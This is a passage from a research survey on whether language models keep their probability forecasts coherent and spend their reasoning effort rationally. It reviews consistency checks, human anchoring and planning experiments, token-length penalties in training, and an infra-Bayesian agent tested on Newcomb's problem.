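These failures are not due to a shortage of computing power. To be coherent, a model only has to settle on probabilities for the four ranges and add them up. It could do this even in separate sessions if it always started from the same four estimates. Andrews and Sarkar tried something close to this by telling the model to count the past returns in each range and then adjust the proportions using its own judgment. The arbitrage profit rose sharply, perhaps because the adjustments varied with the question. Giving the model the finished counts lowered the profit.

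### Repairing one check at a time

The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used questions about real events, taken from prediction markets and news articles. It applied ten checks, each for a different rule of probability. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke each rule at least as badly as a forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

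| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
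| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

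Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. Across models, violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make the forecasts of a system based on GPT-4o mini coherent. For each question, their program generated a logically related one, obtained both forecasts and replaced them with the coherent pair that an arbitrageur would move them to. The resulting forecasts can still be incoherent. For example, if the system gives 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the program averages each claim's forecast with that of its paraphrase. The first claim then gets about 0.55 and the second about 0.65, even though they are equivalent.

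Repeating the procedure on its own output should further reduce violations of the rule it targets. Paleka and colleagues proved that these violations shrink to zero if every forecast converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 and the program always generates the same related question. But with pairs of questions, each round doubles the number of queries, so four rounds take 16 queries.

In the experiments, the repaired forecaster became more coherent on the rules it was repaired for, but it did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, so a program can satisfy several rules without making sensible forecasts.

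### When the model has to infer a hidden fact

The expected-evidence rule is a case of the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent models obey this law. In one problem, a model has to estimate the probability that a textile plant will close, using reports from sources that may be careful or careless. One source is a newspaper, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

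Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session. The gap is the difference between the model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

| Model | Mean gap (log odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 500 |
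| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 1,100 |

The gaps were close to zero on artificial problems with every number given. They were largest on problems where the model had to combine several uncertain claims and turn words such as "usually" into numbers. On those problems, the mean gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

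One of the few failures on a purely numerical problem involved a table showing how 300 batteries from two production lines had been charged and how many had kept their capacity. Potash asked what share would keep their capacity if every battery were charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, the share among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. Its other answers were all correct and implied that the share would be 60.5%.

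Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean gap in log odds, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Much of Gemini's disagreement persisted across all three wordings. Four of the seven models had persistent incoherence that was clearly above zero, though for GPT-6.1 Sol it was small.

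Answers with larger gaps were also less accurate in every model, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. A gap is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. The implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

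Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. Differences between models could have many causes, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. On average, the gap was neither larger nor smaller for the wording that led to more reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that a little more reasoning on a question doesn't help. It doesn't show what would happen without reasoning, because all seven models reasoned before answering and nobody deliberately varied the length.

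### Predictable changes of mind

Coherence also applies to beliefs over time. An agent's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow. A logical inductor's probabilities meet this requirement in the long run. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions stay consistent when it continues a simple sequence, such as coin flips, itself. A model saw 50 flips and then generated more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's probability of heads. Given the first *n* flips, it should assign the same probability to heads on flip *n* + 1 as on flip *n* + *k*. The paper gives the example of a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished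 and a model fills in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it does this, the drug will look better or worse even though nobody has treated another patient.

They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the models passed when they continued the flips for 25 steps, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common over 100 steps. With normally distributed numbers instead of flips, every model they tried violated the property in at least some settings. A small risk of deviating at each step could explain why long sequences are harder. If the risk is 1% per step, the chance of at least one deviation is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

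These tests assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin partway through would fail them, because distant flips might come from a different coin. Text on the internet contains many sequences that change partway, so a network could have learned to expect this. The results of Falck and colleagues are evidence against the claim that the models apply Bayes' rule to a fixed, unknown coin, but the models could still be applying it to some other set of hypotheses.

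He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how beliefs change while a model reasons. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the earlier belief:

later belief − earlier belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the earlier belief doesn't predict the change. With a score of 0.1, the change is on average 4 percentage points higher for questions where the model started at 80% than where it started at 40%. A positive score therefore suggests that reasoning strengthens the model's initial view.

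The study covered forecasts, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. These are the scores per reasoning step when the models reasoned step by step without a special system prompt:

| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
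| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

With two other system prompts included, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

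Random errors in the measured starting beliefs can't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o overestimates a starting belief, the later change will look too low, which lowers the score. Cautious wording is a more serious problem. A model that starts with a neutral summary and gives its opinion only at the end will appear to become more confident, even if its opinion never changed.

A coherent agent can also get a positive score if it starts out underconfident. Suppose it gives 60% to many claims that are almost all true and 40% to many that are almost all false, and then finds good evidence about each. It will move up from 60% and down from 40%, as Bayes' rule requires. In that case, reasoning should make the forecasts accurate, but He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate when the score was further from zero. At a score of 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were typically worse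 than always answering 50%.

### Are stated probabilities beliefs?

All these studies infer what a model believes from what it writes, but there is more than one way to get a probability from it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two of these ways on Qwen3.8-27B. They gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked whether a given label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

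When Li and colleagues read the model's probability of writing "yes" as its next token, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to state a probability, the sum was off by 0.122. The sums were mostly too low with the first method and slightly too high on average with the second. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first method gave less than 50% both to a statement and to its negation. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that some of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement. They also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to output calibrated probabilities. Its sums were off by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

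In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state that a violation shows only that at least one of two assumptions is false, that the model's beliefs are coherent or that the measurement reflects them. They measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and taking the share that agreed. On 31% of questions that require two facts, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second part given the first fact. They count this as incoherent because the second part alone should be easier.

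Some of the 31% may be coherent. Suppose someone asks a model who is married to a film's director. The model has the wrong director in mind and is sure who that person's spouse is. If the question then names the actual director, whose marriage the model knows nothing about, its confidence should fall. When the model stated its confidence, it broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mostly because it was nearly certain of every answer.

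Whether the beliefs or the measurement are at fault matters for the Dutch book argument, even if it hardly matters to someone who relies on the numbers. The argument concerns the prices at which an agent would bet, and none of these studies had the models bet. If a model's stated probability is 70% but it consistently chooses as if the probability were 40%, its choices are better evidence of what it believes, and they might be more or less coherent than its stated probabilities.

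### Capability and computation

More capable models are often more coherent. Coherence correlates with accuracy, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more coherent than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. But the trend is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a lower arbitrage profit than the much newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar ran each model at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned. Matta and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and most of their measures of coherence.

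The effect of extra computation on coherence depends on how the model uses it. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3 8B more coherent on two-part questions, reducing the average gap between its confidence in the whole and the product of its confidence in the parts from 0.244 to 0.144. It hardly changed how much the model's confidence varied between paraphrases. Assessing 14 related claims together improved coherence much more than averaging repeated answers to each one. This makes sense because a model can reason at length about a claim without considering the related claims that its answer has to be consistent with.

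### Evidence about a criterion in the limit

None of these measurements refutes logical induction as a description of networks, because the criterion allows any finite total of errors. But they count against some claims about how a model would behave if it answered forever. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so there is little reason to expect its errors to stop. Suppose a bettor trades one share in total on each new set of 14 stock claims. At the measured rates, over 1,000 sets the bettor would make a sure gain of about $199 from Mistral Small 3.2 and about $2 from GPT-OSS-120B. If these gains continued without end, neither model would be a logical inductor.

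A system that keeps improving is a more interesting case. Researchers would have to decide what counts as a day in the theory, such as a training step or a fixed amount of reasoning, and measure how quickly the arbitrage profit falls. If the profit on day *n* is 1/*n*, the total reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 days and grows without limit, whereas if it is 1/*n*², the total never exceeds 1.65. A long record could make one of these patterns much more plausible, though the pattern could always change later. If days are measured in reasoning tokens, Potash's comparison of wordings gives no sign that the gaps shrink.

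A theorem with a finite bound would be much easier to test. It might state that a network trained in a certain way loses at most $5 in total to a bettor who only compares claims with their negations. One experiment could refute that, but nobody has proved such a bound for a large language model.

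## Tests of resource rationality on people and on reasoning models

A set of probabilities is coherent or incoherent regardless of how long the agent took to produce it. Resource rationality also depends on whether the thinking was worth the effort. Psychologists have tested this in people for years, and researchers have recently begun to test it in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer.

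### Adjusting a first guess

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the United Nations had more or fewer African members than the number that came up. They then asked for the exact figure. People's estimates were too close to the irrelevant number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, called an anchor, and don't adjust it enough.

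In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and Huys tested the idea that people stop adjusting an estimate when the expected reduction in error from another step isn't worth the time. If so, they should adjust less when delays carry a larger penalty, and more when errors do.

In the first experiment, 24 people predicted when someone would catch a bus, given the timetable, ten past departures and the time the person reached the stop. Each prediction earned up to 100 points, worth one cent. Depending on the round, participants lost either 30 points or none for each second of thinking, and either 10 points or none for each unit of error. In the second experiment, with 43 people, the researchers supplied an anchor by first asking whether the person would leave before or after a certain time. The table shows how far predictions moved, on average,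 from the anchor toward the actual departure time.

| Costs | People's own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Only errors cost points | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither costs points | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both cost points | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Only time costs points | 19.6% | 24.5% |

Both costs had the predicted effect in both experiments. The second experiment is also evidence against an earlier theory that people adjust only from anchors they came up with themselves.

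The percentages are harder to interpret. When people lost points only for time, they would have scored highest by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they still adjusted. Bus delays are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary less than the actual departure times, which would look like insufficient adjustment. The experiments therefore show that people respond to penalties in the right direction, but not that they stop adjusting at the best point. Lieder and colleagues add that two levels of each penalty are too few to distinguish gradual adjustment from a switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

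### Paying to look ahead

Another group of psychologists designed a game that makes the steps of planning visible. The player guides a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Each position has a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which stays hidden until the player clicks on it, and every click causes a three-second delay. The researchers calculated the best strategy for choosing clicks, given an assumed penalty per click. They fitted this penalty, along with a level of random error, to each player's behavior. The calculation then determined where the player should click and when to stop.

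The 95 players in the first experiment earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. The researchers also tried 48 combinations of simpler rules, with three to nine fitted parameters each, and tested how well these and the best strategy predicted clicks left out of the fitting. The best strategy predicted 45 players most accurately. For another 41, the most accurate model was a version of a simple rule, which is to keep exploring whichever path looks most promising. The two are hard to tell apart in this game because the simple rule is nearly optimal.

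A second experiment, with 298 players, separated them better by varying where the large gains and losses were. If they are at the ends of the paths, the best strategy is to follow one path to its end before looking at another. If they are at the beginnings, it is better to check the first position on every path. Players changed the order of their clicks accordingly. In seven of the eight environments across four experiments, the optimal model predicted people better than every combination of simpler rules. The one-step rule, which stops as soon as no single further computation is worth its cost, generally did poorly at both earning points and predicting people.

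The main exception was that players tended to look at positions in the order the spider would reach them. When players could click anywhere and the order made no difference to the best strategy, 92% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76% for the optimal model. In a later road-trip planning task, the optimal model predicted best only after the researchers added a fitted preference for this order.

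The habit may reflect a real cost, since it is often easier to imagine events forward than backward. But adding a cost to explain a deviation is open to the objection that some set of costs could make any behavior look rational. In a dissertation on planning, Felso fits a cost function with several parameters, including a cost for looking further ahead, so a person's seemingly poor planning may turn out to be optimal for them. Costs fitted this way still need to be tested on a new task.

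### Leaving obstacles off the map

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, fixed the cost before they collected the data. Their participants moved a dot through mazes on a screen. In the model, a person first decides which obstacles to include in a mental map and then plans a route on that map. The value of a map *c* is

VOR(*c*) = *U*(π_c) − |*c*|,

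where π_c is the best plan according to the map, *U*(π_c) is how well this plan does in the real maze, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step through the maze costs one point, so including an obstacle costs as much as taking an extra step. The model chooses each map with probability proportional to exp(VOR(*c*)/0.1). If including an obstacle saves three steps, the model almost always includes it. If it saves none, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 against.

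In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model was likely to include. A simpler explanation is that people notice whatever is near their route, so the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for planning. After solving a maze, 78 people were asked which of two obstacles had been in it. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

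Ho and colleagues compared the model with ten rival predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and its role in standard search methods. They put all eleven into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. On each of nine measures, removing their predictor worsened the fit the most or second most. Their predictor also helped explain what people remembered, even after the researchers accounted for the memories of 168 others who had only looked at the mazes or followed a marked path through them.

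This is stronger evidence than the spider game provides, because the main comparisons used no fitted cost. But it only concerns which map people end up with. To identify the best map for seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues planned a route on all 128 possible maps, which takes far more work than planning once on the complete map. They don't suggest that people do this, and they leave open how people find good maps.

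### Reasoning tokens and response times

Researchers usually measure a reasoning model's effort by the number of tokens it writes before its answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared this number with human response times. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used seven types of problem, and both people and models found arithmetic the least demanding and puzzles made of colored grids the most. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 across types. The correlation across types is based on only seven data points.

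Results on other tasks are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar match on problems that involve finding the best explanation for some facts, even after accounting for problem length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that both people and models put more effort into harder decisions about moderating online content. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words.

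A high correlation is weaker evidence for resource rationality than it may seem. Researchers normally correlate the logarithms of the two quantities, so a model that always wrote ten times too many tokens would get the same correlation as one that wrote the right number. The best amount of effort also doesn't always rise with difficulty. If a problem is too hard to solve with any practical amount of reasoning, the best strategy is to give up quickly.

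Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of de Varda's tasks, including a condition with no reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. They present this as evidence that the model doesn't reason as people do, but it counts even more strongly against the claim that the model is resource-rational. If reasoning tokens add almost nothing to accuracy, a resource-rational model would use close to none whenever saving tokens matters, however well its token counts match human response times.

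Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on hard problems because hard problems had longer solutions in their training examples. That may be part of the explanation, but models that learn only by imitating another model's reasoning match people less well. Hu and Wang cite an average correlation of 0.34 for such models and 0.64 for the models they imitate, which learned from rewards for correct answers.

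Hu and Wang varied the reasoning-effort setting of two GPT-OSS models between low, medium and high. On arithmetic, the number of tokens barely changed, and the correlation with people across types of problem was about 0.89 at every setting. The models wrote more for harder arithmetic in 47 of 48 comparisons. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting only limits length, and that the models learned in training how to divide their effort among problems. The low setting is the closest thing these models have to a high penalty for taking time. People in the bus experiments adjusted less when that penalty was higher, but the models used about as many tokens on arithmetic at the low setting as at the others.

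### Testing pairs or eliminating them

A resource-rational agent should also choose a suitable method. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether models do this, using logic problems that amount to finding which two of several switches control a light. Each problem gives the rule, for example that the light is on only when both switches are on, and a list of trials with the position of every switch and the state of the light. The model can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out.

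The researchers tested DeepSeek R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B on 3,000 problems, which had between 3 and 16 switches and used ten different rules. Another language model, Kimi-K2, classified the strategy in each response, and its labels matched the researchers' own for 86% of a hand-labeled sample. The models mostly tested pairs of switches one by one when there were three switches, and so only three pairs, but they used elimination much more often when there were 16 switches and 120 pairs.

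The researchers then tried to predict the strategy from the features of the problem. Their best statistical model used the number of pairs, the number of trials and the interaction between them. It had a pseudo-*R*² of 0.16, meaning that its log loss was 16% lower than that of a model that always predicts the average frequency of each strategy. A model using only the number of pairs had a pseudo-*R*² of 0.147. Some of the remaining variation must come from Kimi-K2's mistakes, but problem size still leaves most of the choice of strategy unexplained.

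Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality is "an emergent property of inference-time scaling itself", meaning that it arises when models reason at length, without any reward for saving computation. The models do shift strategy, but this doesn't establish the conclusion, because showing that a strategy is optimal requires a penalty for the resources each strategy uses, and they never state one. By their own analysis, the two strategies take about the same number of steps in the worst case.

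The models used elimination less when the rule was that the light is on if exactly one of the two switches is on, and the Qwen models almost never used it. Hu and colleagues argue that trials under this rule eliminate few pairs, so elimination isn't worth the memory it requires. But if each switch is on at random half the time, a trial under this rule eliminates about half of the pairs, which is more than the average of three eighths under the rule that both switches must be on. A trial under that rule eliminates three quarters of the pairs when the light is on and one quarter when it is off.

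Elimination may still be harder under the "exactly one" rule, because the model must track pairs. Under the rule that both switches must be on, if the light is on, the model can cross out every switch that was off. So the theory predicts elimination if the computation required depends on how many pairs remain, and may predict testing pairs if it depends on the work of tracking them. A proper test would estimate how many tokens each strategy needs to reach a given accuracy, then check whether the models use the one that needs fewer.

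The lack of a reward for short reasoning is also less informative than it seems, because the models learned from text in which people already use different methods for small and large problems. Developers usually cap response length during training too, so a method that takes too long may earn nothing. Hu and colleagues themselves mention that longer reasoning might reflect the models' difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results rather than a sensible allocation of effort.

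### Reasoning too long and too little

Further reasoning that makes a model's answers worse is a mistake even if the number of tokens used doesn't matter. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports such a decline for the model R1-32B. When the researchers controlled the length of its reasoning, accuracy was 53.8% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 48.2% at 12,000 to 16,000. The decline was similar when they did not control the length, but that result alone would be weak evidence because models tend to write more on problems they are likely to get wrong. On a set of competition math problems, the best token limit was about 1,000 for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

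*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open-weight models on four groups of benchmarks and determined a reference stopping point for each response. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after this point, and the average for individual models ranged from 41.1% to 74.4%. Continuing to the end lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of tokens after the stopping point was largest on math problems (78.8%), but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points there, compared with 17.0 points on difficult science questions.

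These figures probably overstate how much a model could have saved, because the stopping point is chosen after the response is finished. Suppose a model finds the right answer early and then checks it. The check was useless in hindsight, but that couldn't be known beforehand. If the chance of a correct answer fluctuates during the reasoning, picking the best moment afterwards will also make the end look worse.

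*The Coupling Tax* (2026) estimates how much a model could gain on grade-school math problems if its token budget were fitted to each problem. An oracle that assigned every solvable problem its smallest sufficient budget in advance would use 21.7% fewer tokens than a fixed limit of 512 and solve 3.0 percentage points more of the problems. Turning reasoning off helped much more. Qwen3-8B without reasoning solved 87.0% of the problems with an average of 147 tokens. With reasoning on, it could not match this even with twice the token limit, because it often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. An agent that took its limit into account would have answered sooner.

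Models can also give up on an idea too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews research on this "underthinking", including a finding that wrong responses had 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought. Harder problems probably account for part of the difference. A model can reason too much in total but too little about each idea, so counting tokens isn't enough to tell whether it uses them well. The spider game avoids this problem because it records where people look as well as how often.

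For commercial models, it is often unclear whether extra reasoning is excessive. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running models with reasoning enabled. For GPT-5.5 on difficult science questions, this share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the highest setting. If the other costs stayed the same, the model used about 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens. The paper describes the accuracy gains from such increases as small, but a small gain can still be worthwhile. If the extra reasoning costs 2 cents and raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, it pays whenever a correct answer is worth more than $2.

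Reasoning can have benefits besides accuracy. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, more reasoning made the strongest models less susceptible to nudges such as a preselected default option. But for GPT-5, even low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run with a default as without one. A person might accept a default to save effort, whereas Gemini used more, possibly because it spent tokens evaluating the default.

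### What would count as a failure

The theory, taken literally, already fails for people. Players of the spider game earned fewer points than they could have with the same number of clicks, so they weren't using the best strategy, however much they wanted to avoid clicking. A defender can reply that other things also took effort, such as remembering what they had seen. This reply is less convincing for a reasoning model, because developers can measure its computation directly.

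But a model fails only if a better strategy was available to it. Stopping points chosen in hindsight were not available, but a simple rule such as "stop after 4,000 tokens" was. Developers could choose such a rule using one set of problems and test it on another. If it raised accuracy without using more tokens, the model's own stopping rule was not the best available. The calibration theorem has a similar condition, that no simple adjustment of a network's outputs lowers its loss. A rule that saved tokens and left accuracy unchanged would show that the model was inefficient for anyone who pays for tokens, but not that training had failed to maximize reward, if the reward was only for correct answers.

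Comparing different models is less useful. In Potash's coherence tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 40 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and was less coherent. This doesn't show that DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoned too long, because GPT-6.1 Sol's strategy may not work with DeepSeek's weights.

The bus experiments suggest another test, in which researchers vary the costs by telling a model the price of each token and the value of a correct answer. A resource-rational model should reason less when tokens become more expensive and more when the answer becomes more valuable. If both amounts double, the best strategy stays the same, so the length of its reasoning shouldn't change. This prediction is only approximate for people, because an experimenter can't double the effort of thinking. For a model, the prediction requires no cost fitted to data, though training only for correctness gives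 a model no particular reason to respond to a price in its prompt.

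## Systems built to follow a bounded norm

Developers can encourage a model to use fewer tokens by penalizing token use during training. Researchers have also written programs that follow infra-Bayesianism or logical induction directly, or have trained language models to resist exploitation by a bettor. These attempts test in practice both whether anyone can compute what the norms require and what an agent gives up by following them.

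### Charging a model for its reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained Llama models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward for a piece of reasoning is how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty that grows with its length. A hundred tokens that raise this probability from 20% to 90% are probably worth writing, but a hundred that raise it from 90% to 91% probably aren't. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for each question, the researchers fine-tune it on those with the highest reward, and the cycle repeats.

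The workshop version of the paper reported that its method used 47% fewer tokens than prompting with a few worked examples. The latest version reports a saving of 20% to 37% across three models, with about the same accuracy. It also compares the method with STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers.

Training a model to reason more briefly does not necessarily make it better at matching the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question. Prompted to reason step by step, an off-the-shelf Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 222 tokens on hard questions and 221 on easy ones. After training on the new reward, a model of the same size wrote 145 on hard questions and half as many, 72, on easy ones. After STaR, it wrote a third fewer on easy questions than on hard ones. But for the model with 8 billion parameters, this difference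 was 36% after either method, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it more sensitive to difficulty than STaR did. On a benchmark that was not part of training, this model used 28% fewer tokens with the new reward than with STaR, but scored 36.4 instead of 40.2. De Sabbata and colleagues call the performance similar, and the margins of error do overlap, but the loss could still be real.

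Later methods often use a simpler objective, which *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes as

maximize E[*R* − β × number of tokens],

where *R* is the reward for the answer. This is the resource-rational formula with a fixed price β per token. The paper objects that the penalty treats useful and useless tokens alike. As a norm, that is no defect, because a useful token costs as much to produce as a useless one and earns its price back by making a correct answer more likely. The difficulty is in learning, since training gives one reward to the whole response and can't tell which tokens earned it. The paper's own method adds penalties only in correct responses, and only to tokens that the model was unsure about and that come after the length of an efficient response to the same question.

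In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a plain length penalty can backfire. They gave Qwen3 models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the fraction of the maximum length used. The 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning got shorter at first, with no loss of accuracy, but then grew again, mainly because its wrong responses became longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to carry a solution through.

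They replaced the penalty with a comparison. For each question, they split the sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half, then penalized length if the shorter half was more accurate and rewarded length if the longer half was. This shortened the same model's reasoning by 37% on average. The rule still differs from the norm. When the model always answers a question correctly, the two halves tie and the rule applies no pressure to be brief, although a resource-rational model would save tokens there.

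Training may change the strength of a length penalty, even a well-chosen one. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) point out this problem in GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose eight responses are all correct, and a small length penalty gives four of them a reward of 1 and the other four 0.99. After the division, the gap between the two groups is as large as if four had been right and four wrong.

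Kassenaar and colleagues dropped the division and trained a small model to begin each response by choosing little, brief or extended reasoning. On a set of competition math problems, the model used 41% fewer tokens than before, while the share it solved fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. During training, the model samples a mode with a slight advantage more often, which strengthens that mode further until the others disappear. To prevent this, the researchers forced the model to try every mode early on, capped the length of the two briefer ones, and added a correction that pushed it toward using each mode a third of the time. Resource rationality does not imply that each amount of reasoning is right for a third of problems. The researchers needed the correction because training did not reliably find a good strategy, even though the reward penalized longer reasoning.

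Developers of larger models use length penalties too. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model whose training gives long correct responses less weight than short correct ones and does not change the weight of wrong responses. With this adjustment, the model's outputs were substantially shorter and its rewards were about the same.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Infra-Bayesianism is harder to turn into a penalty. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal and colleagues try to implement it with a small hand-written program. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many affine measures, but most of them never determine the worst case. The program stores only the corners of the set, much as three points are enough to describe a triangle. The infra-Bayesian update creates no new corners, so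 the list never grows. The agent goes through a grid of policies, some of them randomized, and picks the one with the highest worst-case value across the stored measures. With only one measure on the list, it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian with the same hypotheses.

Aryal and colleagues then tried it on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

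| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $10 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $11 | $1 |

Two-boxing pays $1 more in either column, so causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice brings about, recommends it. But suppose the predictor can read the agent's policy and is right with probability α. Always one-boxing is then worth 10α on average, and always two-boxing is worth

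11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α.

One-boxing is better when 20α > 11, so the accuracy α must be above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing is worth $2. The agent one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it.

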